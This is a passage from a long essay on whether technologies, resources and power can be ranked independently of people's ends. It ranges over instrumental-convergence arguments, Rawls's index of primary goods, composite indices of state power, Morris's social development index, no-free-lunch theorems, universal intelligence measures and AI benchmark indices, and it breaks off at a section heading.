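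An agent can have reasons to refuse a technology even without conflicts of interest. Bostrom also considers a superintelligent agent that has no serious rivals and can decide global policy alone. Such an agent might foresee no use for a technology, or find that developing it would take too many resources, especially if it cares little about the distant future. It might fear for its own stability, like the world government that worries about rebellion. It might have made a binding commitment not to develop the technology, and still be bound by it when the technology would be convenient. Or it might have a final value that forbids a certain line of research. A free and perfectly secure version of the technology would address the worries about use, cost and rebellion, but it would not satisfy an agent whose values forbid the technology.

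### Ends that need little

Some ends are easy to achieve in full. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin gives the example of wanting to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop. He is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

Bostrom's answer to cases like this is that an agent can always use more resources to make sure it has succeeded. An agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips could count them repeatedly. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that it has made a mistake, and that each check removes nine tenths of the remaining risk. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. More resources always help a little, provided that checking doesn't set back anything the agent cares about. But if each check carries a 0.1 percent risk of ruining a paperclip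 without the agent noticing, the agent should check once and stop. Bostrom's answer works for an agent with a single goal, but a person who wants gum usually has other goals too, such as getting home.

A person's whole plan of life is harder to fulfil than any one wish. According to Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, Rawls saw a plan of life as a mosaic of smaller plans that people fulfil separately, so they do not simply succeed or fail at it. Someone with plenty of money for gum may not have enough for her daughter's education. This supports the case for all-purpose means, since a person with many ends is likely to have at least one that more money would serve.

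Sharadin uses the gum in a more general argument. If resources are useful for almost any goal, then acquiring them must promote almost any goal, and he asks what "promote" means. The natural answer is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but more likely than what? One of his examples is an academic called Artie, who wants tenure:

| Artie's plan | Chance that he adopts it | Chance of tenure if he does |
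|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | 88% | 95% |
| Publish sporadically | 10% | 75% |
| Never publish | 2% | 0.1% |

Before he decides, his overall chance of tenure is about 91 percent. Measured from that baseline, publishing sporadically works against his goal, because it lowers his chance to 75 percent. Yet it is far better than not publishing at all. Sharadin shows that other baselines, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing, give the wrong answer in other cases.

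Sharadin treats every claim that an act promotes a goal as a comparison between two acts. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure when compared with never publishing, but not when compared with publishing regularly. Acquiring a vast amount of resources rather than none would promote almost any goal. But acquiring a vast amount rather than a moderate amount would not help an agent buy gum, and it would defeat the goal of being middle-class. An agent with an open-ended goal, such as computing more and more digits of pi, could always use more resources, but Sharadin distinguishes having them from pursuing them, since pursuing a vast amount is harder and can fail in worse ways. Tarsney also mentions that seeking power can rule out a quiet, private life.

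On a rival account, an act promotes a goal when it makes the world match the goal more closely. Sharadin argues that a world in which he has a million and one dollars matches his goal of buying gum no better than one in which he has a million. Applied this strictly, though, the account does not count buying a train ticket as promoting a journey, because having a ticket is not part of travelling. Sharadin notes that philosophers who favour the account usually combine it with one about probability. The strict version would count against nearly every means, so it gives little reason to doubt that all-purpose means are useful.

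Sharadin argues against the claim that superintelligent machines would have reason to acquire resources without limit, and a defender of technical superiority can accept most of what he says. A ranking of techniques already compares one thing with another, and if it holds the inputs fixed, the extra effort of pursuing more doesn't affect the result. Dominance also allows ties, so it is enough that the millionaire is no worse at buying gum than the person with a dollar. The comparisons still reveal a weakness, because money and energy come closest to serving every end when the alternative is to have almost none, and people choosing between two modern techniques are often choosing between plenty and slightly more.

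### Ends that forbid certain means

Someone who wants to be middle-class can give away most of a fortune they come into, so this goal is less of an exception than it seems. The same reply works even better for Kis's ascetic, who objects only to keeping wealth. The more he earns, the more he can give to others, so a well-paid job is as useful to him as to anybody.

With other restrictions, it matters exactly what the person rules out. A vegetarian who inherits a butcher's shop can close it and be no worse off. Thorstad, who would not rob a bank, could not make up for robbing one by giving the money to charity, because he objects to the robbery and not to having the money. Some acquisitions are also impossible to give up. A government that regrets its chemical weapons can destroy them, but its chemists will still know how to make more.

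Within the limits that a person accepts, more is usually still better. A vegetarian, for example, can benefit as much as anyone from a bean that yields twice the crop. One can therefore rank the techniques that a given restriction permits, and the problem arises only in comparing a permitted technique with a forbidden one. But different people forbid different things, so there may be few techniques that everyone accepts.

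People who want little, or who refuse to use many means, may also need resources to protect the way they live. Franciscan friars vowed to own nothing, individually or as an order, but they still needed roofs, books and food. From 1245 the popes owned these things on their behalf. In 1322 John XXII, who opposed the order's doctrine of poverty, renounced this ownership, which threatened to make the friars owners against their will. More influence at the papal court would have helped them without necessarily breaking their vow. This argument is weaker for a pacifist community with armed neighbours, because its only effective defence may be the force it rejects.

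### Ends about power itself

Some people care about how much power there is, or who has it. Suppose a new machine raises one man's income from 10 to 30 and everyone else's from 10 to 12. Everyone has more money, but an egalitarian who values equality for its own sake may prefer the old arrangement. If the rich man shares his gains, everyone can be equal and better off than before, and the egalitarian should welcome the machine. If he refuses, the machine has moved her further from her goal and given him more money to resist her with.

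Giving things away is less helpful to those who oppose domination. Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her life as he pleases, even if he never does. On this view, the slave of a kind master is still dominated. The master does not end the domination by promising not to use his power, or by giving it to someone else, who becomes the slave's new master. He has to abolish the power or put it under a control he cannot escape. The assumption of free disposal therefore fails in a new way, because opponents of domination object to the unused option itself.

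Jacques Ellul went further and proposed an ethic of "non-power". The phrase is in the subtitle of *Theology and Technique* (2024), an unfinished book he drafted in the 1970s, which his family and a group of scholars assembled after his death. By non-power he meant that people should agree not to do everything they are able to do. He distinguished this from powerlessness, in which they have no choice. His model was Jesus, who could have called on legions of angels when he was arrested but did not.

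Ellul did not think people could simply direct technique towards better ends. In a 1983 essay, excerpted in The Frailest Thing's *Jacques Ellul on Technique As An Obstacle To Ethics*, he complained that those who want humanity to impose ends on technique never specify who is to do it. Most politicians do not understand the techniques, and each specialist understands only a tiny part. Ellul added that technique has already shaped the people who would have to judge it, through their schooling, work, television and consumption. Rognon (2024), in *Theology of Technique*, explains that Ellul came to think it was a bluff to present technical progress as progress in freedom, because he thought people were losing freedoms for the sake of power and efficiency.

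Ellul's point that techniques shape people's ends is a problem for ranking techniques by those ends. If a technique changes people's ends in ways that favor it, it will score better after they adopt it than before. A survey of satisfied users would then be poor evidence that the technique was better for people who were still deciding whether to adopt it.

Valuing non-power need not conflict with the theorems about option sets, because a person can refrain only from what she is able to do. If she values restraint, she needs the option that she declines. Someone who has no army, for example, shows no restraint by not invading anyone. But someone who thinks that people should stop developing new powers would count the larger option set itself as a loss.

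Tarsney accepts that some agents may dislike seeking power for its own sake, and that this rules out the strongest kind of convergence, in which an agent with random goals is practically certain to choose the more powerful position. But he thinks weaker claims may survive, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no reason to think an aversion to power more likely than an attraction to it. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose the more powerful of two positions is worth 0.1 more to an agent as a means, and the agent's liking for power itself is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The agent then chooses the more powerful position unless its liking is below −0.1, so it does so with a probability of 60 percent. If the range is −1 to 1, the probability falls to 55 percent. The probability stays above 50 percent however wide the range, but it gets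 closer to 50 percent as these feelings become stronger.

This helps predict what unknown agents will do, but the ends of particular people are known. Weighing a banker's love of money against a friar's vow of poverty does not show that the friar would be better off in a richer order.

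## Comparing different resources on one scale

Suppose the friar and the banker come to agree, and everybody wants more energy and more influence. A government can afford either a dam or a pipeline. The dam would yield 10 units of energy and 4 of influence over neighbouring countries, while the pipeline would yield 6 of energy and 7 of influence. Neither project yields more of both, so agreeing that more is better does not settle which to build.

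To choose, the government needs a weight for each good. If energy has weight w and influence has weight 1 − w, the dam scores 10w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 6w and the pipeline scores 6w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − w. The scores are equal when w is 3/7, or about 0.43, which makes a unit of energy worth three-quarters of a unit of influence. The dam is better if energy is worth more than that, and the pipeline is better if it is worth less. How much energy is worth relative to influence depends on what the government wants to do with them.

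Giving the two goods equal weight doesn't avoid the question, because the answer then depends on the units. With the figures above, the dam scores 7 and the pipeline 6.5. If a statistician measures influence in units half as large, the dam's influence becomes 8 and the pipeline's 14, and the pipeline leads by 10 to 9. Multiplying the two goods instead of adding them removes this problem, since the pipeline then leads by 42 to 40 and stays ahead in any units. But multiplication also assumes an exchange rate, with a 1 percent gain in energy roughly making up for a 1 percent loss of influence, and a government that mainly needs energy has no reason to accept that rate.

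### An index of primary goods

Rawls faced this problem because he held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged, whom he identified by their share of primary goods. Wolff (2022) points out in *The Indexing Problem* that choosing between two arrangements becomes hard when one promises more opportunity but less wealth than the other.

Rawls thought he could limit the problem of weighting primary goods. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, quotes his reasons. A just society gives everyone the same basic liberties, so those need no weights. Better-off people usually have more of each remaining good, so only the worst-off group's bundles need weighing. For that group, Rawls proposed to ask which combination a representative member would rationally prefer, and he admitted that this relied on intuitive estimates. Primary goods were supposed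 to remove the need to compare how well off different people are, but the economist Kenneth Arrow replied in 1973 that with more than one primary good, the weighting is "in principle as difficult as the problem of interpersonal comparability".

Members of the group may also disagree about the weights. Suppose three of them compare three bundles of authority, income and wealth: A is (3, 2, 1), B is (1, 3, 2) and C is (2, 1, 3). One member gives the goods weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, another gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the third gives them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. Two of the three then prefer A to C, two prefer C to B, and two prefer B to A. They all want more of every good, but majority voting gives no consistent ranking of the bundles, as in Condorcet's paradox.

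Arrow had proved in 1951 that this difficulty is general. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete and consistent ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair only by how people rank that pair, it follows one person's preferences regardless of what everyone else prefers. Charles Plott in 1978 and Douglas Blair in 1988 reached similarly negative conclusions about Rawls's index.

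In 1990, the philosopher Richard Arneson described the choice as a dilemma. If everyone's bundle gets the same weights, people with unusual aims can complain that someone else's idea of a good life decides how well off they are. If each person's preferences set the weights, the index seems to become a measure of satisfaction, which Rawls wanted to avoid. Fleurbaey thinks a fixed reference bundle offers a way out. He asks what multiple of it each person would find as good as what they have, and the person with the larger multiple counts as better off. This respects each person's ranking and needs no measure of happiness.

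Someone still has to choose the reference bundle. Suppose Ann has 10 units of income and 4 of authority, and gives income nine-tenths of the weight. Ben has 6 of income and 7 of authority, and gives income one-tenth. If the reference bundle is one unit of each good, Ann's holdings are worth 9.4 bundles by her weights and Ben's are worth 6.9 by his, so Ann is better off. If the bundle is three units of income and one of authority, Ann's holdings are worth 3.4 bundles and Ben's 5.8, so Ben is better off. Fleurbaey suggests an equal share of everything there is to distribute as one possible reference, because people may have a right to it. That reason is about fairness, not about which bundle is more powerful.

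Even having more of everything does not always settle who is better off. Allan Gibbard noticed in 1979 that this idea can conflict with respect for people's own preferences, and Fleurbaey gives a simple proof. With the same weights as before, Ann and Ben produce a contradiction:

- Ann with (6, 7) is better off than Ben with (5, 6), because she has more of both goods.
- Ben is better off with (5, 6) than with (11, 5), because he prefers it.
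- Ben with (11, 5) is better off than Ann with (10, 4), because he has more of both goods.
- Ann is better off with (10, 4) than with (6, 7), because she prefers it.

It follows that Ann with (6, 7) is better off than Ann with (6, 7), which is a contradiction. Fleurbaey shows that the same conflict arises when people have sets of options instead of bundles. One person can still rank two techniques when one gives her more of everything. But the conflict affects comparisons between rivals with different ends, because a country with more of every resource than its neighbour may still be further from what it wants.

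The economist Amartya Sen raised another objection in his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?". People differ in what they can do with the same goods, depending on their health, climate, working conditions and body size. Suppose an aid agency can send a village either 10 units of grain and 4 of medicine or 6 of grain and 7 of medicine. Everyone there wants to be well nourished and healthy, and for most of them a unit of grain helps as much as a unit of medicine. The first shipment is better for them, by 14 to 13. The second is better for villagers with intestinal parasites, who get only half the nourishment from their food, by 10 to 9. So the ranking of means can change from one person to the next even when their ends are the same.

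Sen proposed comparing people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, instead of the goods they hold. Capabilities also need weights, and Sen proposed keeping only the rankings that hold under every weighting in serious dispute. For example, if nobody gives energy less than half the weight, everyone can agree on the dam without agreeing on an exact weight. Sen thought this "intersection approach" could settle many comparisons. But someone must first establish that nobody's weight is below 3/7, and that requires knowing something about people's ends.

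### Money as the common scale

Markets already provide exchange rates between resources. Suppose one farm yields 10 tonnes of fuel crops and 4 of grain, another yields 6 and 7, and both crops sell at the same price. Without trade, neither farm ranks above the other, because each yields more of one crop. With trade, the owner of the fuel farm can sell 4 tonnes of fuel crops, buy 4 of grain and end up with 6 and 8, which is as much fuel crop as the grain farm yields and more grain. The fuel farm is therefore better for anyone who wants more of either crop. If fuel crops fetched half the price of grain, the grain farm would be better for all of these people, since its owner could sell 3 tonnes of grain, buy 6 of fuel crops and end up with 12 and 4.

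This makes money a much better common scale than an arbitrary set of weights. The ranking does not depend on what the farm's owner wants, but it does depend on prices, and so on what other people want and can pay. Suppose the local market has 30 tonnes of each crop. Nine villagers, with 10 coins each, want only grain, and a haulier with 120 coins wants only fuel. If they spend all their money, grain sells for 3 coins a tonne and fuel crops for 4, so the fuel farm's harvest is worth 52 coins and the grain farm's 45. Now suppose the same ten people share the 210 coins equally. Grain rises to 6.3 coins and fuel crops fall to 0.7, so the grain farm's harvest is now worth more, at 48.3 coins to 32.2, even though neither the farms nor anyone's wants have changed.

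Money is useful for nearly any end because other people want it for their own ends, and market prices weight those ends by wealth. A statistician who values two techniques at market prices is therefore using buyers' weighting of ends.

The argument from trade also works only if trade is possible. A besieged town cannot exchange its fuel for grain, and a producer large enough to flood the market cannot sell everything at today's price. Some goods have no market. A government cannot sell 4 units of energy for 4 units of influence over its neighbours at a posted price, so it cannot choose between the dam and the pipeline by comparing prices.

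### Power as the common scale

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether power could serve as a kind of currency. David Baldwin argued in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that it could not. He defined power as getting others to do what they would not otherwise do, and he thought that a claim about power is not very informative unless it specifies who is to do what. Nuclear-armed bombers help deter a nuclear attack, but they were of no use for quickly rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea seized in 1968. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear attack would be certain to lose the election.

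Baldwin used this point to explain why supposedly strong countries often fail to get their way. Many people said the United States had the means to win in Vietnam but lacked the skill or the will. Baldwin objected that this lets analysts explain away any wrong estimate of a country's power. He thought it more accurate to say that the Americans held a great bridge hand but were playing poker, meaning that their resources were suited to a different kind of contest.

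Baldwin also cited Frank Knight, the critic of technical efficiency, who wrote in 1921 that something is a resource "solely because of the uses to which it can be put", and that even its quantity depends on the use. Baldwin's example was that oil and uranium were not power resources before the nineteenth century because nobody had a use for them.

Baldwin thought that some resources are more specialised than others. Money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises are useful in most situations. But he thought that no political resource is nearly as widely useful as money, and that having more of a resource can reduce a country's influence. For example, a government that stores enough food for a seven-year famine will find it harder to refuse when poor countries ask for food aid.

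Robert Art (1996), in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, defended the view that military power is useful for much more than war, though he did not claim that it is as versatile as money. A resource is fungible if one can use it for many purposes, as one can use money. American protection, for instance, made Western European governments less afraid of one another, which made it easier for them to open their markets. A government can also link issues by offering protection in return for economic favours. Baldwin returned to the subject in 1999 in *Force, fungibility, and influence*, as did Art in *Force and fungibility reconsidered*.

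Art's examples show that force can serve many ends, including some that have nothing to do with fighting. But it serves them through people who want protection or fear attack. A government with no enemies will give little in return for protection, and Baldwin points out that threatening to beat a masochist will fail. To know how much power an army confers, one must therefore know something about the ends of the people it might influence, even if one can ignore its owner's ends. The generality of force, like that of money, depends on what other people want, and far fewer people will accept protection as payment than will accept cash.

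### Measuring the power of states

Governments and scholars have tried to give each state a single score. Baldwin discusses a formula by Ray Cline, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA. Cline added points for population and territory, economic capability and military capability, then multiplied the total by the sum of his scores for strategic purpose and national will. The Soviet Union scored 67.5 and the United States 35. Part of the gap came from strategic purpose, for which Cline gave the Soviet Union 0.8 and the United States 0.3. He gave high marks for clear plans for "international aggrandizement", so a country that wanted to be left alone would score lower.

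The most widely used measure, the Composite Index of National Capability, leaves strategy and will out. The latest data, in the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, cover 1816 to 2022. The index has six components:

- total population
- urban population
- iron and steel production
- energy consumption
- military personnel
- military expenditure

Each component is expressed as a state's share of that year's total for all states, and the state's score is the average of its six shares. The components have equal weight, so a third of the score depends on people, a third on industry and a third on the armed forces. A large error in one component can therefore change the score substantially. A typing mistake once listed Russia's military personnel for 2000 as 15.2 million instead of about 1 million, and correcting it reduced Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

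Using shares solves the problem of units, but it allows a third state to change how two others rank. Suppose the world contains two states and the index counts only steel and soldiers. State A has 10 units of steel and 4 of soldiers, and state B has 6 and 7. B ranks slightly higher, at 0.506 to 0.494. Now a third state joins the system with no steel and 5 units of soldiers. A's share of the soldiers falls from 0.36 to 0.25 and B's from 0.64 to 0.44, so A moves ahead by 0.44 to 0.41, although neither state has gained or lost anything. Each soldier now adds less to a state's score because the world total is larger.

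The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) calls it a sometimes questionable assumption that equal amounts of a component contribute equally to every state's capability. The measure omits geography because its effects depend on which two states are being compared, and political institutions because they affect how efficiently a state uses its capabilities. The documentation says the measure is meant to reflect what scholars agree are the main components of capability, not to be the best predictor of success in diplomacy, crises or war.

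The capability ratio, the standard measure of relative military power, divides one state's score by the combined score of the two rivals. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that it was barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes end. They then used machine learning to build a new score from the same underlying data, and it predicted outcomes better by an order of magnitude. The raw figures evidently contain useful information that is lost in a simple average. But the new score was fitted to the results of past disputes, so it measures what helps to win disputes. The same method applied to trade talks might well combine the figures differently.

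Michael Beckley proposed a different correction in his 2018 article "The Power of Nations". He argued that standard measures exaggerate the power of poor countries with large populations because they count a country's gross resources without subtracting what it must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. Since historical data on these costs are scarce, he approximated net resources by multiplying gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) by GDP per person. Williams's *The Balance of Power and War* describes a related measure, "surplus domestic product", which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz introduced in 2020. It is GDP minus the minimum needed to keep the population alive.

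The economist Angus Maddison's estimates for 1870 show how much the correction matters. The table uses 1990 dollars and assumes, for illustration, that subsistence costs $400 a year per person.

| Measure | Britain | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $100 billion | $190 billion | China leads by 1.9 to 1 |
| GDP above subsistence | $88 billion | $47 billion | Britain leads by 1.9 to 1 |
| GDP × GDP per person (Britain = 100) | 100 | 31 | Britain leads by 3.2 to 1 |

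Britain had by then defeated China in both Opium Wars, which fits the two net measures much better than GDP. Beckley found that net resources predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past two centuries more accurately than gross measures did. This does not show whether his formula is better than Carroll and Kenkel's score, because they tested theirs on militarised disputes in general. The choice between gross and net measures also affects whether China or the United States ranks first today. The Composite Index has put China ahead since the 1990s, while Beckley concluded that the American lead was much larger than people usually assume.

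Beckley's correction is reasonable for predicting which of two states will win a contest, but it treats the food people eat as a loss. For a government whose main purpose is to feed its people, that food is the useful output. By Beckley's formula, a country that supports twice as many people on the same GDP has half the power, though some governments would count the extra lives as a success.

A codebook from the University of Denver's Korbel School defines power as a state's potential "to realize its desired outcomes in the international system". This definition refers to each state's own ends, but an index that uses the same weights for every state cannot reflect the difference between a state that wants to expand and one that wants only to trade.

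### Measuring the development of societies

In *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010) and *The Measure of Civilization* (2013), the historian Ian Morris tried to compare whole societies over some 16,000 years. He defined social development, roughly, as a society's ability to get things done. His index compares the most developed parts of the West, which begins in the Near East and later includes Europe and North America, with those of the East, which is centred on China and later Japan. It scores each region on four traits, and on each trait the region that scored higher in 2000 gets the maximum of 250 points for that year. These are the rounded scores for 2000.

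| Trait | What Morris estimated | West | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | Energy used per person per day | 250 | 113 |
| Organisation | Population of the largest city | 156 | 250 |
| Information technology | Literacy and means of communication | 250 | 189 |
| War-making capacity | Military strength | 250 | 13 |
| Total | | 906 | 565 |

The West's lead in 2000 does not depend much on the weights. With the other three traits weighted equally, organisation would have to make up about 61 percent of the total weight for the East to come out ahead. Morris also argued that errors in his estimates would have to be large, and mostly in one direction, to change the overall pattern.

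But the equal weights apply only to the year 2000. War-making and information technology have grown so much faster than the other traits that they hardly count in earlier periods. By Morris's estimates, the West had about 43 points in the year 1. Energy capture provided 34 of these, Rome's population of a million provided 9, and the other two traits together provided less than a fifth of a point. If Morris had given the four traits equal points in the year 1, war-making and information technology would make up more than 99 percent of the West's score in 2000. Nothing about the societies themselves determines in which year the traits should count equally.

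Morris expected several objections: that ranking societies dehumanises people, that social development is the wrong thing to measure, that he had chosen the wrong traits, and that he had got the facts wrong. Critics have raised versions of all four. The factual objection is serious for the early periods, where many figures are rough estimates, but better evidence could in principle answer it. Evidence alone cannot answer the objection to the traits, because choosing them depends on what one thinks a society should be able to get done. Someone who cares about how ordinary people live has little reason to count the size of the largest city, and a pacifist has little reason to give a quarter of the points to war-making. Morris did not present his scores as moral judgements, but the phrase "getting things done" doesn't specify which things, just as Hobbes's definition of power doesn't specify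 which good the power is for.

Energy capture is a particularly bad measure of technique, though it seems the most neutral of the traits. If a new stove heats a house with half the fuel, and the household burns no extra fuel for anything else, its energy capture falls, and so does its contribution to the index. The Composite Index has the same defect, because it counts energy consumption. The anthropologist Leslie White, on whose work Morris drew, had allowed for this in the 1940s by multiplying the energy a society uses by the efficiency of its technology. But a stove's efficiency depends on what its owner wants from it.

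## Measuring general capability and compute

General capability, the ability to perform well across many different tasks, looks like a better candidate for a measure that doesn't depend on ends than performance at a single job, such as a stove's. If one system is better than another at almost everything, it should be better whatever its owner wants done. Mathematicians have proved that no system can be better at every task one could define, but this doesn't rule out one being better at all the tasks people care about.

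### Averaging over every possible problem

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published their "no free lunch" theorem about search methods. A search method is a procedure for finding the highest value of an unknown function by checking one point at a time, and it can use the values found so far to choose the next point. They proved that, averaged over all functions with finitely many points and finitely many possible values, every method that never checks a point twice does equally well.

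The smallest interesting case has two points, a and b, each with a value of 0 or 1. That gives four functions, and methods can differ only in which point they check first.

| Value at a | Value at b | Does checking a first find the maximum at once? | Does checking b first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Each order succeeds on the first check in three cases out of four. The orders also do equally well on average when there are more points, because the functions that fit the values seen so far take each possible value equally often at any unchecked point. Those values therefore don't help a method choose where to look next, and a method that moves towards higher values does no better on average than one that moves away from them.

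This is compatible with Turner and colleagues' theorems, which show that some positions suit most goals. Those theorems fix the environment, vary only the goal, and assume that the agent knows both. Wolpert and Macready vary the problem itself, and their searcher doesn't know which problem it faces. In Turner and colleagues' setting, relabelling the rewards never takes away the right-hand room's extra freedom. If one also averaged over environments, so that the left-hand room had that freedom just as often, neither room would have an advantage.

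Averaging over all functions gives most of the weight to functions with no pattern. Fewer than one in 500 lists of 1,000 binary digits have a description at least ten digits shorter than the list itself. Real problems usually have some pattern. For example, a point near a mountain top is usually high too, so climbing is a sensible way to look for the summit.

In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that the theorem also holds for a smaller set of functions, each counted equally, exactly when the set contains every rearrangement of each function's values among the points. Such sets become rare as the number of points grows. With two possible values, 7 of the 15 sets qualify when there are two points, but only 31 of 65,535 qualify when there are four. One method can therefore be better than another on average over the problems people actually have, but finding out which requires knowing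 what those problems are.

### Weighting problems by their simplicity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a weighting in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their measure of an agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π),

where the sum runs over environments μ.

- π is the agent, represented by the rule that selects its next action from everything it has observed so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The sum includes every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1.
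- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

Rewards come from the environment, so each environment includes a goal, and Υ is a weighted average over goals and situations together. No program can calculate K for all environments, so in practice one can only approximate Υ.

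A bigger difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language. Legg and Hutter measure it on a chosen "reference machine". A program for one machine will run on another with a translator added, so changing machines changes K by at most the length of a translator. That is harmless for many purposes, but a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100.

Suppose there are just two environments, a maze and a card game. On one reference machine, the shortest program for the maze is 3 bits long and the shortest for the card game is 12. An agent that gets the full reward in the maze and nothing at cards scores 1/8, while an agent that does the reverse scores 1/4,096. On a second machine, the maze takes 12 bits and the card game takes 3, so the two scores are swapped.

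Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that, for any agent a computer program can implement, some choice of reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Other choices bring the score of AIXI, the ideal agent Hutter designed to maximise expected reward across all these environments, close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

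They also proved that no agent dominates another when the list includes every computable environment. For any agent and any rival that would act differently at some point, some environment gives the full reward to whoever does what the first agent does at that point, and nothing to anyone else.

A defender of the measure could reasonably reply that nobody would choose such contrived machines or environments, but the ranking then depends on a judgement about which machines are natural. Simplicity is also a poor guide to what people want done. A short program can set the task of computing digits of pi, but simulating a toddler who needs looking after would take a very long one.

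### One factor behind many tests

The weights would matter much less if the same systems did well at everything. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he developed factor analysis to find out whether a few hidden quantities could explain such correlations. Researchers have since applied similar methods to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, using their scores on standard sets of test tasks called benchmarks.

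In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single component, close to an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Three components accounted for about 97 percent, and the second mainly reflected mathematics and coding. Kipnis and colleagues analysed more than 5,000 models in *metabench* (2025) and found one common factor, whose rank correlation with the total score on six benchmarks was 0.94. In 2025, Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI also found a general component, along with a smaller one he called "Claudiness". Models that score high on it, such as Anthropic's Claude models, are relatively good at acting as agents and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

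How much a general factor helps to rank two models depends on how far apart they are. Suppose the factor accounts for 80 percent of the variation in each of ten tests, the rest is specific to each test, and all quantities are normally distributed.

| Lead on the general factor | Chance of winning a given test | Chance of winning all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 99.8% | 98% |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 61% | 0.7% |

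A general factor that accounts for 80 percent of the variation can support a claim of near-dominance when a strong model is compared with a weak one, but it supports very little when the comparison is between two rivals near the top.

The correlations also have several possible causes. Larger models trained on more text tend to improve at many tasks together, and developers also train their models for the same popular benchmarks. A factor analysis covers only the tests included in it, which mostly measure things that researchers and customers want. It gives no evidence about tasks that nobody has thought worth testing, though that may not matter much for ranking techniques by people's actual ends.

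Epoch AI uses a statistical model of this kind for its Capabilities Index, which it launched in 2025. The model predicts a score on each benchmark from the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The formula makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, but it assumes that the model with the higher C should do better on every benchmark. It treats any reversal as noise, including one that reflects a real difference in what the models are good at.

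Different measures can show different trends as well as different rankings. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four metrics, including the index, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three.

### Overall scores, science and coding

Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine evaluations across four equally weighted areas: knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. When the company introduced the current version in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58 points but led only three of the nine evaluations, while five other models led the rest. One of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 12 points lower overall but had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the two coding tests.

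New models changed the order in November, and the ranking again depended on the task. Claude Fable 5.2 came first overall. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, but first on a test of scientific research tasks. Astra was second to Fable on a set of hard physics problems and no better than its predecessor on coding.

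The next table adds the cost of coding work. The figures come from Artificial Analysis: *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, its report on the OpenAI models, and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

| Model | Overall index | Coding agent index | Cost per coding task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 58 | $15.47 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 58 | $12.61 |

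Neon is the best choice for a customer who cares only about these coding scores and their cost, because it scores slightly higher than either Claude model and is much cheaper. Neon ran in Google's coding program and the Claude models ran in Anthropic's, so the scores compare each model together with its software.

Fable scores four points higher than Neon on the overall index, but an average task costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes, compared with $6.44 and about 21 minutes for Neon. Once cost is included, neither ranks above the other. A laboratory with one very hard problem may prefer Fable, while a firm with thousands of routine problems may prefer Neon.

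A new version can even be worse than the old one for some purposes. OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, gained two points on the overall index but lost three on the coding agent index. Artificial Analysis traced the loss to a test of questions about code, where the new version scored 14 points lower because its answers were more likely to omit key facts. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second among all models for factual knowledge, but at maximum effort it had a hallucination rate of 59 percent. The rate measures how readily a model guesses when it lacks the answer. This may not bother users who can check the answers, but it gives those who need a model to decline rather than guess a reason to choose another one.

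Changing the list of tasks can also change which model ranks first. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best AI models to be most valuable, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, although they found it weak at software engineering. They are open about selecting tasks by economic value, which makes their ranking more useful to investors than to local governments.

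### Measuring control without setting goals

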